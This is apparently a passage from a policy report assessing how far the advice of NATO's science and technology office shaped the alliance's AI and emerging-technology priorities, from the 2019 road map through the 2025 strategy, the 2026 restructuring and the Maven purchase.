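The suggestion in 2020 that AI research was reaching a plateau proved wrong. Chollet and colleagues (2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 model scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning, and later models have scored far higher. The AI winter that the office suggested in 2023 could still come, since the period it gave begins in 2028.

Reding and Eaton judged in 2020 that human-level AI was unlikely by 2040. It is too early to say whether they were right, but their judgement looks less secure than it did. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, enough for a gold medal. Success in mathematics is still not the general ability they had in mind.

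In 2025, the NATO Science & Technology Organization was nearly certain that chatbots would become able to influence people's behaviour and decisions, but wrote that no method existed to measure this. The second claim was already out of date, since researchers were measuring changes of opinion after conversations with chatbots. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that such conversations reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth on average.

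## How far has the office's advice set NATO's research priorities on AI?

The office has had more influence over how NATO organises research than over the importance NATO attaches to AI. The alliance's leaders and defence ministers made AI a priority in a series of decisions between 2019 and 2024, and there is little public evidence that the office shaped them. The office led the drafting of the 2025 science and technology strategy, which does not mention AI.

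### The main decisions

Most of the dates and approvals below come from NATO's web page *Innovation and technology*, which has a timeline of the alliance's work on emerging and disruptive technologies (EDTs). NATO uses this term for the technologies it expects to change defence most.

| Decision | Who approved it | The office's part |
|---|---|---|
| EDT road map, December 2019 | NATO's leaders | None in the drafting, according to one official |
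| EDT strategy, February 2021 | Defence ministers | An exercise in the same month, then several reports |
| AI strategy, October 2021 | Defence ministers | A review of AI research ten months later |
| Revised AI strategy, July 2024 | NATO's leaders | Not publicly known |
| Science and technology strategy, June 2025 | Defence ministers | Led the drafting |

NATO's web timeline includes an outside advisory group's reports but omits the office's Trends reports and the 2025 science and technology strategy. An editor's choices on a web page are weak evidence of influence, but they suggest that NATO's innovation policy and its research organisation have separate histories.

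An earlier science and technology strategy, from 2018, was in force throughout the first four decisions. The Science and Technology Board is responsible for such strategies, so this one came from the research side of NATO. It dates from Thomas Killion's time as Chief Scientist, before the alliance had agreed on a list of emerging and disruptive technologies.

### The 2019 road map

The road map named seven areas: data, AI, autonomy, quantum technology, biotechnology and human enhancement, hypersonic technology, and space. Its purpose was to organise NATO's work on them and help allies consider what they meant for defence.

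Herzog and Kunertova (2024), in *NATO and Emerging Technologies*, reported that the STO was not involved in drafting the document, and that NATO's discussions therefore lacked real technical expertise. They called this a paradox, since the STO could already give NATO's leaders technology forecasts. Their evidence is an interview with one unnamed senior official in Brussels in March 2023, more than three years later. They do not say which part of NATO the official worked for, so a reader cannot tell whether this person saw the drafting or had a reason to favour this account of it.

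The official may well be right, but people who take no part in drafting can still comment on a text or supply background papers. The timing suggests some contact. The office published its 2020 Trends report only three months after the leaders' decision, and the report covered the same seven areas plus materials. The office probably knew what was on NATO's list while it was writing the report.

Herzog and Kunertova point out that data, space and autonomy are not strictly technologies, and treat this as a sign of the missing expertise. The example is not convincing, because Reding and Eaton used the same three categories in the office's own report.

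Another official told Herzog and Kunertova that nearly half of the STO's studies over the previous decade had dealt with technologies that NATO now calls EDTs. They concluded that NATO was "rebranding its existing work". On this account, the scientists did not need the road map to decide what to study, and the politicians settled on subjects that national laboratories had already chosen. But the estimate covers all EDTs, including drones and hypersonic weapons, so AI's share is unknown. Categories as broad as "data" and "space" would also cover much ordinary defence research.

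#### Changes to the list

Defence ministers have changed NATO's list of emerging and disruptive technologies (EDTs) twice, each time by endorsing an annual report on innovation and EDTs. In February 2022 they added two areas: novel materials and manufacturing, and energy and propulsion. A year later they added next-generation communications networks and removed data. That left nine areas, and NATO still listed nine in November 2026. AI and autonomy have been on the list throughout.

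NATO gave a slightly different reason from Wilton Park's for removing data from the list. It said data had become part of so much of the alliance's other work, including its digital transformation, that it no longer needed a separate place. NATO still considers data essential to every technology on the list.

The addition of materials is the best sign that the office influenced the list, since its 2020 report had covered the field two years earlier. The evidence is weaker for energy and propulsion, because ministers added that area the year before the 2023 Trends report covered it.

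### The EDT and AI strategies

Under the February 2021 strategy, *Foster and Protect*, allies should develop and adopt technologies with both civilian and military uses, and protect themselves against hostile use of those technologies and against interference with their own research and companies.

In the same month, the office ran the online game that it later used for the 2023 Trends report. According to NATO STO's yearbook for 2021, the results "significantly supported" further analysis, including work on the EDT strategy. Because so little time separated the game and the ministers' decision, the game probably did more to help NATO carry out the strategy than to shape it.

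In March 2021, after ministers had endorsed the strategy, the Deputy Permanent Representatives Committee, where the allies' deputy ambassadors oversee innovation policy, made a more definite request for advice. It asked the STO to review its research on autonomous and quantum technologies, report on faint early signs of new technologies, and contribute to an assessment of what adversaries and competitors were developing. The office worked on the last two tasks with national experts, universities and the NCI Agency, and planned to deliver a combined report in early 2022.

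The yearbook does not list AI among the subjects, although AI overlaps with autonomy. Ministers had already chosen the technologies, so the committee was asking for help in understanding them. Wells's foreword to the yearbook similarly describes the STO's work as "reflecting" NATO's policy initiatives.

The office's contribution would be hard to isolate. Herzog and Kunertova wrote that roughly a quarter of NATO's personnel were involved in establishing and implementing the strategy on emerging and disruptive technologies, and that many national delegations learned about the technologies as they went along.

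NATO's AI strategy of October 2021 set out six principles for responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. STO scientists had worried about explainability and reliability for years. But the US Defense Department had adopted similar principles in 2020, so NATO did not need its own scientists to suggest them.

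In the foreword to the August 2022 review by Granak and colleagues, Wells presented the review as support for an effort NATO had already begun, and hoped it would guide the allies as they brought AI into their strategy and forces. The review could help people apply the AI strategy, but it came too late to inform the original text.

NATO's leaders endorsed a revised AI strategy at their Washington summit in July 2024, partly to take account of generative AI. NATO names the Digital Policy Committee, not the STB, as its lead committee for AI. That committee also oversees its own scanning for new digital technologies, which analysts follow with the help of an AI-assisted tool. The office therefore does not lead on AI policy and is not NATO's only source of advice about where the technology is going.

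### The 2025 science and technology strategy

The strategy that defence ministers endorsed on 5 June 2025 is the office's clearest contribution to alliance policy. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported in *The Ministry of Defence has joined the development of NATO's Science and Technology Strategy* that Ukrainian specialists worked on the strategy with the STO, and that it would define the STB's policy for six years.

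NATO (2025) set three goals in the strategy:

- **Anticipate and invest.** NATO should identify the fields of science most likely to matter, attract people who know them, and provide enough money and good tools for working together.
- **Safeguard and protect.** It should protect its experts, meetings and information from rivals, and promote its principles for the responsible use of technology.
- **Orchestrate and energise.** Its many research and technology bodies should share information and get results into use faster, with more direct contact between researchers and the armed forces.

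These goals are about people, money and organisation. The strategy does not rank technologies, and AI appears only in the announcement (NATO, 2025), which lists it with quantum technology and biotechnology as examples of fields for more investment. Leaving AI out of the strategy is defensible, because a list of favoured technologies could soon look dated. But a Chief Scientist who wants more AI research cannot point to an explicit request for it in the strategy.

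The strategy makes the STO a source of advice and the "focal point of coordination" for all of NATO's science and technology. NATO describes eight communities, including military, digital, innovation and intelligence, whose bodies it created independently of one another. The STO can bring these bodies together but has no authority over most of them. On the military side, the head of Allied Command Transformation leads on science and technology and is responsible for keeping research priorities in line with military needs.

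The strategy acknowledges that putting technology to use quickly requires "resourcing and synchronization at a level that does not exist in NATO". It calls for more investment but contains no budget, and it leaves funding to the nations.

Two parts of NATO were writing technology strategies at about the same time for different purposes, an example of the coordination problem. The office was still revising the strategy in December 2024 when the NCI Agency presented one of its own. The agency's chief technology officer told an audience in Florida that it had selected technologies that would bring NATO closer to digital transformation (Breaking Defense, 2024).

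At their summit in The Hague later in June 2025, NATO's leaders endorsed a separate plan to get new products into service within 24 months. NATO traces this plan to its 2024 annual report on emerging and disruptive technologies, not to the science and technology strategy.

### From priorities to research projects

The Chief Scientist has a more direct route to research through the Science and Technology Board (STB). In 2021 the Science and Technology Organization (STO) used the results of its online game to look for gaps in that year's research programme. Between May and July, the committees and the maritime research centre then presented their work to the Board in eight online meetings and asked for guidance on specific questions. The STO called the meetings a great success but did not say what changes the Board had asked for.

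The Board can also issue a "challenge" on a subject that spans more than one committee, but a nation must lead the work. After a planning workshop in 2024, the Board accepted Portugal's offer to lead one on military operations that combine land, sea, air, space and cyberspace.

In 2023 the Board approved a strategy for the Collaborative Programme of Work, covering 2024 to 2030. According to NATO STO's *2024 Highlights*, the strategy requires changes to the STO, its support office near Paris and the wider network of scientists. One of the first changes was the Technology and Science Incubation Panel, a committee for early-stage ideas that the STO created in 2024 to start work in 2025.

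Quantum technology is an example of a research priority that both the Board and the office backed. It is one of the panel's two themes, and the panel took over an existing challenge on the subject. The office also helped to pay for quantum research at the maritime centre. By 2024, 31 of the programme's more than 400 activities were in the field.

There is no equally clear figure for AI. The same yearbook describes individual AI projects, such as those on radar and the planning of sensor networks, but gives no total. The 2021 yearbook has a chart of activities by EDT, with a warning that one activity can count under several headings, especially data, AI and autonomy. The 2022 review's total of 78 activities is too loose a count to serve as a figure for AI. These sources cannot show whether AI's share of the programme grew after NATO adopted its AI strategy, which would be the most useful test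 of whether the strategy changed research.

#### The 2026 restructuring

The programme was undergoing a larger restructuring in July 2026, when the French general Patrick Aufort took over the support office from John-Mikal Størdal, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *New chief at NATO's research organisation STO*. The restructuring introduces capability coordination groups, each covering one area of military operations. They are meant to get research results to the people who develop military capabilities and to tell researchers what those people urgently need.

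NATO's 2026 vacancy notice for a staff officer in the air group describes how this should work. The officer will build a network of people from the allies and NATO bodies, work with them to identify the most important gaps, and help draw up research plans to fill those gaps. The officer will also recommend activities to the scientific and technical committees, help write proposals, and assess the military relevance of new proposals.

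The groups are additional to the committees, of which there are still eight.

The new arrangement could affect AI research more than another strategy would, because it gives capability developers a regular way to influence projects before they begin. It does not obviously strengthen the Chief Scientist's office, since the staff officer will work near Paris and report to the support office's chief of staff.

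AI also fits awkwardly into groups organised by area of operations. An air group might ask for software that helps pilots recognise threats, but it has less reason to sponsor general research on how to test systems that keep learning. The committees may have to protect such research themselves, but it is too early to know because the air officer's post was due to start on 1 October 2026.

### Other bodies that shape AI policy

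The advisory group on EDTs is the body most comparable to the office, because it also advised NATO on which technologies to pursue. The Secretary General set it up in July 2020 with twelve experts from companies and universities. In March 2021 it published recommendations that included a network of innovation centres and new ways to finance private firms. Three months later, NATO's leaders agreed to create the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA), which supports young technology companies, and the NATO Innovation Fund, which invests in them. In NATO's *Annual Report 2021*, the group welcomed "rapid progress" in the areas it had identified.

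NATO dates the beginnings of both DIANA and the fund to June 2020, a month before the group existed. The group may therefore have strengthened a plan that was already under way, even though its advice appears to have become policy much faster than the office's.

DIANA influences research by choosing the problems that companies compete to solve. For its first programme, in 2023, it selected 44 companies from more than 1,300 applicants. Herzog and Kunertova put DIANA's budget at €50 million, which they considered almost symbolic compared with the more than $4 billion a year for DARPA, the US defence research agency. The €50 million is still about seven times what the Office of the Chief Scientist spent in 2024.

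The Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board deals with the responsible use of AI. Its members come from government, universities, companies and civil society, and since February 2023 it has been developing a certification standard to put the principles of NATO's AI strategy into practice. Its influence is limited in the same way as the office's, because NATO cannot enforce such standards. Herzog and Kunertova point out that the success of NATO's AI policy depends on national authorities.

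Allied Command Transformation, which defines the military capabilities NATO needs, argued in *Building Operational Advantage* (2026) that finding new technology was no longer the main problem and that NATO now had to turn useful innovations into equipment that allies can use together. If that is right, better forecasts from the office would do little to speed up the adoption of AI.

### The Maven Smart System

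NATO adopted the Maven Smart System through a different route from STO research. Maven, a product of the American company Palantir, uses AI to combine data from many sources for military commanders. NATO bought a version in 2025, and it reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). NATO's assistant secretary general for cyber and digital transformation welcomed the milestone.

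The STO had been working on a similar problem. One of its research task groups tested a prototype called ANTICIPE, which used AI to extract critical information for commanders. The STO called it the first AI-based decision aid tested in a NATO exercise on collective defence. The group studied whether operators trusted the tool, how much mental effort it required and how well they understood the situation while using it.

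Those results would have been useful to anyone introducing Maven, but it is not publicly known whether NATO used them or whether the Chief Scientist's office advised on the purchase. Maven was already a working product, so NATO did not have to wait for a research programme to develop it. Maven went from purchase to full technical capability in little more than a year, while an STO task group usually takes three years to finish its study.
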